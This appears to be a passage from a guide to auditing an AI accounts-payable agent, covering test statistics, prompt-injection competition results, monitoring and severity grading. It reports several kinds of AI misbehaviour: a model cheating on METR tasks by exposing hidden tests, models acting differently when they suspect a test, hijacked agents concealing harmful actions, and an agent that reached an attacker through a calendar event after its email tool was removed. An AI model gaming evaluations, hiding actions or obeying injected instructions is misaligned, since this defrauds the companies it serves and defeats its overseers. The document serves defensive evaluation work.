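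The cases should include both normal and hostile invoices. Some of the normal ones should be awkward, such as a short delivery or two suppliers with similar names. Someone trying to defeat this particular agent should write the hostile ones. The auditor should reset the agent's stored notes between runs, so that one invoice doesn't affect the next, and test memory separately by leaving the notes in place.

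An agent can get the right result by accident. If the simulated bank crashed as the agent was about to pay for missing goods, the company's money would be safe, but the agent would still have obeyed the hidden instruction. The auditor should therefore read the trace of every failure and of a random sample of passes. The tests also need repeating whenever someone changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions.

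### Why one pass proves little

Because language models are probabilistic, an agent given the same invoice twice can pay it the first time and email the supplier the second. Turning the randomness down reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it, and the agent is then no longer tested with the settings the company uses.

Suppose the agent handles the chair supplier's invoices correctly 90% of the time. A single test would show no error nine times out of ten. But if the supplier sends eight invoices, the chance that the agent gets all eight right is only 43% (0.9⁸).

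Some published scores instead measure whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. This agent has an almost 100% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. Such a score is fair when a person can look at eight drafts of a program and keep the best one, but not when a company is sending payments and can't discard the wrong ones.

The 43% figure holds if the agent has the same 90% chance of handling each invoice correctly and one result doesn't affect another. But an agent that always handles nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fails on the tenth could also average 90%. The auditor can tell which kind of agent it is by running 30 different invoices ten times each. If the chance is the same on every invoice, the failures would be scattered across most of them, whereas if the agent always fails on one kind, about three invoices would fail every time. A consistent failure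 is easier to deal with, because the company can send that kind of invoice to a clerk.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent makes no unauthorised payment in *n* independent runs. If the true chance of one is *p* per run, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

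If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The table applies the bound to 4,000 invoices a month.

| Runs with no unauthorised payment | 95% upper bound | Unauthorised payments a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3,800 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 380 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 4 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

After 300 clean runs, the agent could still make 40 unauthorised payments a month. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. The agent processes 3,000 invoices in about three weeks, so 3,000 runs on past invoices should be practical. Hostile invoices take more work because people have to write them.

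One unauthorised payment in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, or 63 payments a month. Getting back to 1% would take about 473 runs in total, with no further failures. The auditor shouldn't dismiss the failure as a fluke and restart the count.

Restarting the test after a failure also gives a vendor an easy way to pass. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment in 0.5% of runs, about 20 a month, has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without one. If the vendor can make a trivial change and start a new set of 300 after each failure, it has a 63% chance of producing a clean set within four tries. The auditor should fix the number of runs in advance and report every set.

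Small changes between versions are even harder to measure. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the auditor would expect three failures in 300 runs before the update and six in 300 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 2,300 runs of each version.

### Assumptions that an attacker can break

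These calculations assume that the runs are independent, the test invoices resemble real ones, the auditor notices every failure, and the agent doesn't change. Each assumption can fail even when nobody is attacking the agent.

Running 30 invoices ten times each gives 300 results, but results for the same invoice tend to agree. The formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for auditors sharing a model corrects for this. If results for the same invoice have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The upper bound is then above 5%, so there could be more than 200 unauthorised payments a month. Repeating invoices helps find inconsistent behaviour, but 300 different invoices would give a tighter bound.

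The auditor's checks may also miss failures. If they catch only 80% of unauthorised payments, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean runs rises from about 40 unauthorised payments a month to 50.

An attacker can deliberately break the assumptions. Suppose an instruction hidden in an emailed invoice works 2% of the time. Sending 50 such invoices costs almost nothing, and if the tries were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But the tries are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who repeats the same wording may fail every time for the same reason, while one who learns from each failure may do better than 64%.

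An average success rate of 2% could also mean that one wording in 50 nearly always works. An attacker who finds that wording can use it repeatedly, so the average understates the risk. For the same reason, 300 clean runs on ordinary invoices provide almost no evidence about an invoice written to deceive the agent. The upper bound is suitable for reporting accidents, but for attacks the auditor should report who tried, for how long, what they knew about the system and what they achieved.

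### The agent hijacking competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a public competition to hijack agents through prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design and sponsor it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis.

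The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for work such as shopping or finance, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario had an ordinary task, a place where the attacker could put text, and a specific harmful action similar to the agent's normal work. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker puts text in a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

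To succeed, an attack generally had to cause harm and stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final answer concealed it. The pass mark was 7 out of 10 on each criterion. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Every model failed at least once. The table compares the most and least resistant models.

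| Result | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Agent took the harmful action | 1–3% | About 16% |
| Agent took the action and the attack met all the success criteria | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks collected from all models | 2.5% | 45% |

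For the company with the accounts-payable agent, the rates at which agents took the harmful action matter more than the headline rates, because a hijacked payment is a loss even if the agent's summary reveals it.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, because participants had advantages that a criminal would usually lack. They saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off the filters they normally put around their models. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including clumsy ones. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a criminal who already has a working attack has a far better chance than 0.5%. The reruns also show a weakness in the scoring, since the organisers tested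 each attack only once and many successes didn't repeat.

Successful attacks also grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Any stopping point would have been arbitrary, and the same is true for an auditor's own attack tests.

#### Choosing attacks for an audit

Based on these results, an auditor should start with attacks that have beaten strong models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked against Opus. One family of attacks, in which the model was told it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes.

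Public attack collections can mislead an auditor. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that it selected because they worked on Qwen but didn't transfer to any closed model. If the accounts-payable agent runs on one of the closed models in the competition, the auditor should expect it to resist all 95. Gray Swan offers testing on its full collection on request.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a safer choice. The correlation between the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and the success rate of attacks was −0.31, too weak to be statistically significant with so few models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests using such comparisons when choosing a model for an agent.

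#### How long the results last

Attack results go out of date quickly. The main developers have since replaced the models they entered. When the organisers later tested Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the collected attacks succeeded, compared with 45% against its predecessor. CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target and its defences.

Gray Swan has followed that approach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 agents, 44 scenarios and 1.8 million attacks. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.3%, and some of those produced illicit financial actions. The rate is close to the later 3.2%, but this is probably a coincidence, since the models, scenarios and definitions of success differed.

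*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the newer competition up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bug bounty, which pays people for attacks on the software that runs agents in real products. The Beam model's developer calls the event the most realistic so far, but it co-sponsors the bounty, so its assessment isn't independent. Still, testing the finished product addresses a weakness of the original competition, which left out the products' filters.

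### Scores that mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and either the tasks or the rule can be faulty. For example, the scoring rule for a benchmark of payment agents might check the amount of each payment but not the account it goes to, so an agent could get full marks while sending every payment to a fraudster.

An auditor can check a test by trying it on two very simple programs and a careful person. A program that pays nobody should fail on genuine invoices, one that pays everybody should fail on false invoices, and the person should pass. If any of these results is different, the test is faulty, and it is better to find this out before paying for 3,000 runs.

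Agents can also exploit a test without being told to. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began measuring how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

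An agent's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts runs in which it cheated. Suppose an agent completes 240 of 300 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 89% if the tester drops the runs that involved cheating. The auditor should choose the rule in advance and also report the number of runs in which the agent cheated, since that is itself a finding.

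OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. The cheating result is unflattering to OpenAI, so the approval process probably didn't soften it much, but readers can't know whether anything else in the summary changed.

The accounts-payable agent could find similar shortcuts. If the folder of test invoices also contains the answer key, or every false invoice has a number beginning with 9, the agent could pass without checking any deliveries. The vendor could also exploit the test by adjusting the agent to handle published cases. The auditor should store the answers where neither the agent nor the vendor can read them, and hold back some cases for the final test.

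### Differences between tests and real use

Most tests are tidier than the work they are meant to represent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks have clear specifications and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

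Other organisations have found gaps when testing models on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them top Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

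The size of the gap is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with real use, looking at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare Naam's own reconstruction with two companies' measurements of different work, but they support the point that an impressive test score can overstate how well an agent will work in an office.

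Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. In the hijacking competition, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on coding agents and 4.8% of the time on agents with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real working sessions, may have looked more like the material in the models' safety training. The gap could have other explanations, such as differences in the attacks, but if the researchers are right, an artificial test environment can raise the measured failure rate.

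The auditor can make tests of the accounts-payable agent more realistic by building them from old invoices, with their poor scans, handwritten notes and missing order numbers. Changing one detail at a time, such as the account number, keeps the rest of the invoice realistic.

#### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and they sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation seems artificial. A supplier named "Test Supplier Ltd", an invoice for exactly 1,000 euros and an otherwise empty mailbox are all clues. If the model follows the rules more carefully when it sees such clues, the test will underestimate how often the agent fails in use.

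The auditor can check whether an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test by running the same false invoice in an obviously artificial setting and in one copied from a normal working day. If the agent fails more often in the realistic setting, the artificial results aren't a safe guide. Searching the traces for remarks about being tested may also help. Finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it, and many vendors don't show customers the full reasoning.

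METR believes that the wording of its instructions and other features of its test software can influence how often a model cheats. An auditor should therefore test the agent with the company's real instructions, without adding reminders such as "follow all payment rules carefully" that the agent won't receive in actual use.

### Abilities that outgrow the tests

METR measures models' abilities with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so tasks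 that challenge today's models may be too easy for next year's.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes METR's earlier set of tasks as nearly saturated by March 2026, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to be of much use for comparing strong models.

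Longer tasks take more work to build because people have to do them first. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the others relied on estimates. One person would need 2,700 hours, more than a year's work, to attempt a hundred 27-hour tasks once each.

An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined how much these human times matter and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The trend therefore seems more reliable than any one model's time horizon.

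A given proportional increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

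Some abilities are hard to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The best recent models were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results concern tests of AI research, which are much harder to write than false invoices. Even so, an auditor who lets a model design the whole test plan should have an experienced person check it for gaps.

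#### What this means for an invoice agent

The accounts-payable agent's 27-hour time horizon describes tasks that a model completes only half the time, so it doesn't show that the agent can match invoices reliably, even though each one takes a clerk only a few minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about an hour at 80%. METR doesn't report a figure for 99%, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Even at 99%, the agent would get 40 invoices wrong a month. The auditor therefore has to measure the agent's reliability on invoices directly.

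A test result that was correct at the time can also stop holding when the model becomes more capable. Suppose the payment system rejects a 9,000-euro payment and the agent gives up in all 300 runs. After an update, a more capable model might split the payment into smaller ones. The agent passed the earlier test because the old model didn't find this route. If the payment system adds up the payments for each purchase order, it will still block the split payments after the update. The auditor should record which passes depend on such a control and which depend only on the model's behaviour, and retest the second group after every update.

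### Monitoring the agent in use

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it covers real invoices and suppliers and the current version of the model. It can also produce far more data than most tests. If the company checks all 4,000 payments in a month and finds none that were unauthorised, the upper bound on the rate of unauthorised payments in similar months is about 0.075%, or three payments a month.

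The company can start testing before the agent controls any money. For a month, clerks could pay the invoices as usual while the agent drafts the payments it would have made. Each difference would be an error by either the agent or a clerk. This trial would miss anything that happens only when the agent's actions take effect, such as a supplier's reply to a mistaken email, but it costs little and risks no money.

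Once the agent is making payments, monitoring finds most errors only after the money has gone. Holding payments for 24 hours would give the company time to act on an alert. Monitoring can also miss errors if it covers only a sample of payments. If a clerk checks a random 200 of the month's 4,000 payments and finds nothing wrong, nearly 60 of the 4,000 could still be wrong.

Automatic monitors can check everything, but they raise false alarms. Suppose four of about 4,000 payments in a month are wrong, and a monitor catches three of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the correct ones. The clerk will get about 43 alerts, 40 of them false. That is about two a day, which is manageable. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the correct payments, there would be about 400 alerts, and the clerk might stop reading them carefully.

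Monitoring provides less evidence about attacks. A month without a loss may mean that the agent resisted every hostile invoice or that nobody sent one. The competition's attacks were designed to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, so a monitor that reads only those answers would miss many of them. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the full logs are too long and complex for people to realistically inspect. They consider it an open question whether automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning or internal activity would detect hidden attacks.

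Methods for evaluating monitors are also immature. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes measuring the effectiveness of automatic monitoring as work in progress, and METR hoped to learn how effectiveness changes with scale. A company that buys a monitoring product may therefore have only the vendor's figures for how much it catches.

The company can get its own figures by planting false invoices, as in the test of the clerks' approvals. Since these go through the live system, each should list a bank account that belongs to the company, so that a mistaken payment comes back.

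When monitoring finds a wrong payment, the auditor can turn it into a test case. The auditor removes personal details but keeps the invoice's layout, the agent's stored notes and the order of events, then runs the case several hundred times on the copy. If the failure appears only twice in 300 runs, a single rerun after the repair would almost certainly pass even if the repair hadn't worked.

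## Turning test results into a severity grade

Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes three unauthorised payments in 300 test runs, and the board wants to know how serious that is. An auditor can grade the result by comparing it with fixed limits, but there are no generally accepted limits for agents. The grade therefore depends on the limits the auditor chooses as well as on the agent.

### The Eticas grading chain

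Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain how Eticas gets from a test to a grade:

1. The auditor runs a probe, and each observation it produces counts as a check.
2. A formula turns the raw output into a measured value, such as the share of runs in which a model revealed an email address.
3. Severity bands turn the measured value into a severity from 0 to 5. A severity band is the range of values that gets a given severity, and each mechanism can have its own bands.
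4. The subcategory gets a grade from A to E, based on the highest severity among its checks. If it has at least two checks, it also gets a flag (isolated, focal or systemic) for how widespread the failure is.
5. The category's grade starts from its worst subcategory, with an adjustment for how many subcategories raise concern.

Eticas writes one set of formulas, bands and rules for combining results, and reuses it across audits. For each audit, the auditor decides what to test, runs the probes and explains the findings.

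### The published example: leaked personal data

Galdon Clavell and colleagues show the full calculation for one risk, the leakage of personal data. Their figures for GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, come from the public benchmark *DecodingTrust* (2023). The figures illustrate the method but don't show how current models behave.

In the test, a conversation contains someone's email address, and the model has instructions to keep such information private. A user then asks for the address. In the harder versions, the conversation also includes one or three examples of the model giving out private information.

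| Examples in the conversation | Runs in which the model revealed the address | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the subcategory gets an E. It also gets the "systemic" flag, because two of the three checks reached severity 3 or above. "Systemic" is a strong word here, since the checks were three versions of one test on one type of data. The whole privacy category also gets an E, but only because Eticas graded no other privacy risk in this run. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that a representative category grade would require testing the other privacy risks.

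Severity 5 starts at 60% for this kind of disclosure and at 30% for memorisation, in which a model repeats personal data from its training. The reasoning is that people who type an address into a conversation have some idea of the exposure, while people whose details were in the training data have none. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a "first-pass calibration" and expect to refine them.

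*DecodingTrust* ran each version of the test 100 times for each type of data, so the 95% interval for the 51% result is about 41% to 61%, which crosses the 60% limit for severity 5. This doesn't affect the final grade, because the interval for the 84% result lies entirely above that limit. But if the auditor had stopped after the version with one example, chance could have decided between the two worst severities.

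### Why the worst result sets the grade

The three disclosure rates average 45%. That figure would hide the most useful finding, that the model refused a plain request every time but usually complied after three examples. An average also depends on how many easy tests the auditor includes. Adding ten tests in which the model revealed nothing would lower the average to about 10% without any change in the model, while the worst result would stay at 84%.

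Using the worst result has drawbacks too. The more probes an auditor runs, the more likely one of them is to find something bad, so a thorough audit tends to produce a worse grade than a superficial one. Two agents' grades are comparable only if the agents faced similar tests.

Chance has a larger effect on the grade when the grade depends on the worst of several probes. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 1% on each of ten probes, and the auditor runs each probe 300 times. The chance that a particular probe shows a rate above 2% is only about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 28%. If the auditor reruns the worst probe on new cases before settling the grade, a result that was due to luck will probably not repeat.

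A grade based on the worst result can also hide progress. If the company fixes nine of ten serious faults, the grade stays the same. The flag might change from systemic to isolated, which is one reason to publish it with the grade.

### The missing path for agent risks

An auditor of the accounts-payable agent can copy these steps but not the limits. The Eticas method prioritizes five categories: bias and fairness, privacy, reliability, security and misuse, and governance. Agentic AI isn't one of them, even though the taxonomy labels it established. The published run covers only privacy and bias, and Eticas has not shown publicly how to take an agent risk from a probe to a grade.

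Some tests of agents could go under the other categories. A hidden instruction in an invoice, for example, fits the security and misuse category. But Eticas keeps the limits for that category private, along with nearly all its other limits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that one complete example is enough to make the method reproducible, and that showing more would expose the proprietary part without strengthening their case. The example lets others copy the structure, but without the same limits, two firms could run the same probe, measure the same 1% and give different grades.

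Using the published limits for disclosure wouldn't work either, because severity 5, the worst grade, starts at 60%. An agent that made unauthorised payments on half its invoices, or 2,000 a month, would not reach it.

### A provisional grade for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the 300 runs used different ordinary invoices, none written to deceive the agent. Three unauthorised payments are a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. At 4,000 invoices a month, that interval is about 8 to 116 unauthorised payments a month.

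Before the test, the auditor and the board agreed that a rate below 0.5% would be severity 2 (grade B), a rate from 0.5% to 2% would be severity 3 (grade C), and anything higher would be severity 4 (grade D). These limits are invented. The measured rate of 1% gives the agent a provisional C, but the interval spans all three severities.

A longer test could narrow the interval enough to fit within one severity grade. If the agent made 12 unauthorised payments in 1,200 runs, the rate would still be 1%, but the interval would be about 0.52% to 1.74%, entirely within severity 3.

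If the board wants a single grade before anyone can run 1,200 tests, it is safer to agree in advance to grade the upper end of the interval, which gives the agent a D. Grading the measured rate would reward short tests, because an agent with a true rate of 1% has a 74% chance of making no unauthorised payment in 30 runs, which would earn it a B. Grading the upper end would still give a D after 30 clean runs, so the company would have a reason to pay for a longer test.

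#### How the limits change the grade

The next table applies three sets of limits to the same test result.

| Limits between severities 2, 3 and 4 | Grade for the measured 1% | Grades within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | D | C to D |
| 0.5% and 2% | C | B to D |
| 3% and 10% | B | B |

The loosest limits remove the uncertainty only because their B band is wide enough to include 116 unauthorised payments a month. An auditor shouldn't choose limits because they produce a clear answer. A better starting point is the rate at which clerks made unauthorised payments before the company bought the agent, if anyone measured it.

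#### How the sums and the chance of recovery change it

A 50-euro mistake and a 3,200-euro mistake count equally in a failure rate. The board could instead set severity thresholds based on the monthly loss, for example severity 2 below 10,000 euros, severity 3 from 10,000 to 100,000 euros, and severity 4 above that.

| Average unauthorised payment | Share recovered | Expected monthly loss | Range from the interval | Severity (range) |
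|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | None | 2,000 euros | 400 to 5,800 euros | 2 |
| 500 euros | None | 20,000 euros | 4,000 to 58,000 euros | 3 (2 to 3) |
| 3,200 euros | None | 128,000 euros | 26,000 to 371,000 euros | 4 (3 to 4) |
| 3,200 euros | 90% | 12,800 euros | 2,600 to 37,000 euros | 3 (2 to 3) |

Recovering most of the money lowers the severity grade from 4 to 3, although the agent makes just as many mistakes. The company would need evidence for the 90% recovery rate, such as records of how many wrong payments its clerks cancelled during a 24-hour hold. A bank's general policy on recalling transfers wouldn't be enough.

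The ranges in the table still understate the uncertainty, because three payments are too few to estimate an average amount. If the payments were 40, 310 and 4,900 euros, the average would be 1,750 euros, and nearly all of it would come from the largest payment.

Some failures may deserve a poor grade however rare they are. Galdon Clavell and colleagues allow for this in regulated settings, where a single leak of identifying data may justify a higher severity. A payment to a company under sanctions could be a similar case.

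### Grading each action by its effects

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades each run by the worst action the agent took. The scale has seven levels:

- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: a harmful attempt that a safeguard blocked
- L2: a reversible action that affects only the user
- L3: an irreversible action that affects only the user
- L4: an action that reaches another party or shared data
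- L5: an action that gives someone new access or powers
- L6: a series of harmful actions that become more severe

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to simulated office work in which an attacker had planted instructions. With GPT-4o mini, a defence that removed risky tools cut the rate of successful attacks from 40% to 0%. But in one of 55 runs the agent, which could no longer send email, reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark missed this because it checked for an email. A test of the accounts-payable agent could miss an attack in the same way if it checked for payments but not for changes to suppliers' bank details.

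The scale is less helpful for grading the payments themselves. Any completed payment to an outside account would be L4, whether a supplier returned the 50 euros it received or a thief kept 5,000. The automated version also counts only actions that serve an attacker's goal, so an accidental duplicate payment would be L0.

The evidence for the scale is limited too, since it comes from one test suite with few severe cases. For example, a second defence reduced successful attacks from 48% to 40%, while runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. That difference of two runs could easily be chance, although Owiredu-Ashley presents the defence as having made the worst outcomes worse.

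### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, its system for scoring security weaknesses in agents, in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Unlike the Eticas method, AIVSS scores a description of the weakness and the agent, so an auditor can use it without running tests.

AIVSS builds on CVSS, a widely used system that scores software flaws from 0 to 10 based on how easily someone could exploit them and how much damage would follow. CVSS alone can underrate the risks of agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which assesses add-on skills for agents, describes a data exposure risk that scored only 1.84 on CVSS but still received a "suspicious" verdict. The danger came from the skill's instructions, which CVSS wasn't designed to assess.

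The AIVSS formula is

AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the total for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether anyone has exploited the weakness and is 0.97 by default. *M* is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. A final score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical.

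A hidden instruction in an invoice is similar to an attack on agents that shop for people, which *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) gave a CVSS score of 8.3. The accounts-payable agent might get 1 point for paying without approval, 1 for letting ordinary language direct its tools, and 0.5 each for its limited tools, narrow context, variable behaviour, partial logs and temporary notes, for a total of 4.5. The AIVSS score is then 9.0 without safeguards, 7.5 with partial ones and 6.1 with strong ones.

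The auditor's judgement of the safeguards therefore determines whether the weakness is critical, high or medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and says only validated safeguards should count as strong.

#### What the score leaves out

AIVSS has no input for a measured failure rate. An assessor can reflect the difficulty of an attack in the CVSS score, but the grade is otherwise the same whether the hidden instruction works in 1% of runs or 50%. AIVSS doesn't cover the three unauthorised payments in the 300 ordinary runs, because nobody exploited a weakness.

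The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. CVSS alone would rate three of OWASP's ten worked examples as critical, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and the other three as high. High scores are to be expected, because OWASP chose the examples to represent serious risks. But OWASP also advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so the scores can't be used to rank the seven critical examples against each other.

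The lowest of the ten scores is also questionable. In this case, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, and a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1, which is rated high. OWASP explains that the risk comes mainly from the agent's design, so the company should restrict its autonomy or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. This advice is useful, but "high" seems too severe for an assistant that scored zero for tools.

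#### How stable the scores are

The severity grade can also depend on the version of the scoring system. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the total for the agent's features. Their attack on shopping agents scored 7.2 (high). The version 0.8 formula would give about 9.4 (critical), assuming the one feature that changed between versions got the same score.

Different people seem to get similar results from the same version. Aviv and colleagues asked eight raters to score threats independently, and the raters' inputs led to the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. But its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true level of agreement could be much lower. The study also didn't compare the bands with actual losses, so it can't show whether the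 bands were correct.

An auditor can use the AIVSS list of features to explain why a weakness is more dangerous in one agent than in another. A board can more easily check a grade based on a measured rate and an amount of money.

### When to give no grade

If nobody agreed on the limits before the test, the auditor should report the rate and its interval without a grade, because anyone who sets the limits afterwards knows which grade each choice would produce.

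A grade is also a bad idea if the interval covers grades that would lead to different decisions. Suppose the company lets the agent keep paying invoices if it gets a B, but withdraws the agent's bank credentials if it gets a D. Three failures in 300 runs aren't enough evidence to choose between the two unless the board has already agreed to act on the upper end of the interval. The auditor can instead give the board the range of 8 to 116 unauthorised payments a month and the cost of a longer test.

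In attack tests, bad results are more informative than good ones. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send 5,000 euros to a stranger, a single run may justify a poor grade. Even if 300 attacks fail, the auditor shouldn't give an A, because the next attacker may try something else. The auditor also shouldn't apply the limits for ordinary invoices to hostile ones. An agent that obeys 3 of 100 hidden instructions won't necessarily make 120 unauthorised payments a month, because the total depends on how many hostile invoices arrive.

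An untested mechanism should have no grade. For example, if nobody has checked whether false notes in the agent's memory lead to wrong payments, the auditor should leave that grade blank. An overall grade for the agent would hide that gap, even if every payment test went well.

Finally, the type of engagement may rule out a grade. An agreed-upon procedures report can't include a grade such as C, because a grade is a conclusion. The auditor can still report that the agent made three unauthorised payments in 300 runs, and the board can compare that result with its own limits.

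## Reporting provisional findings and deciding when to audit again

Most people who hear about the accounts-payable agent's provisional C will not see the tests behind it. The board may read a one-page summary, and the company's bank may learn only the grade. The auditor has to state the finding's limits in the summary without making a serious risk sound minor.

### Accepted and provisional criteria in one report

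The report should have separate headings for findings under accepted criteria and findings under provisional criteria, because readers couldn't tell them apart in a single list of grades. Suppose the company made 600 payments above 5,000 euros last quarter, and the auditor matched every one to a named employee's approval in the payment system. The approval rule is clear, and another auditor who repeated the work should get the same answer. The rate of unauthorised payments is harder to judge, because the auditor and the board had to choose the limits between grades themselves.

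The provisional findings should go in the summary, not in an appendix, because board members may take "provisional" to mean "unimportant", although it describes the method and not the harm. The auditor can prevent this by listing all the findings in order of possible harm and labelling each one as accepted or provisional. The unauthorised payments would then come first, even though the auditor is more certain of the finding about approvals.

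### One finding, written two ways

An overstated version of the finding might read:

> The accounts-payable agent is secure and 99% accurate. Independent tests graded it C, and its human oversight complies with the EU AI Act.

The agent avoided unauthorised payments in 99% of the test runs, but this figure isn't its accuracy, because it may have held or delayed some of those invoices. Calling the agent "secure" is wrong because none of the test invoices was hostile. The grade appears without the limits that produced it. The Act's oversight rules don't apply to this agent.

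The evidence supports a longer version:

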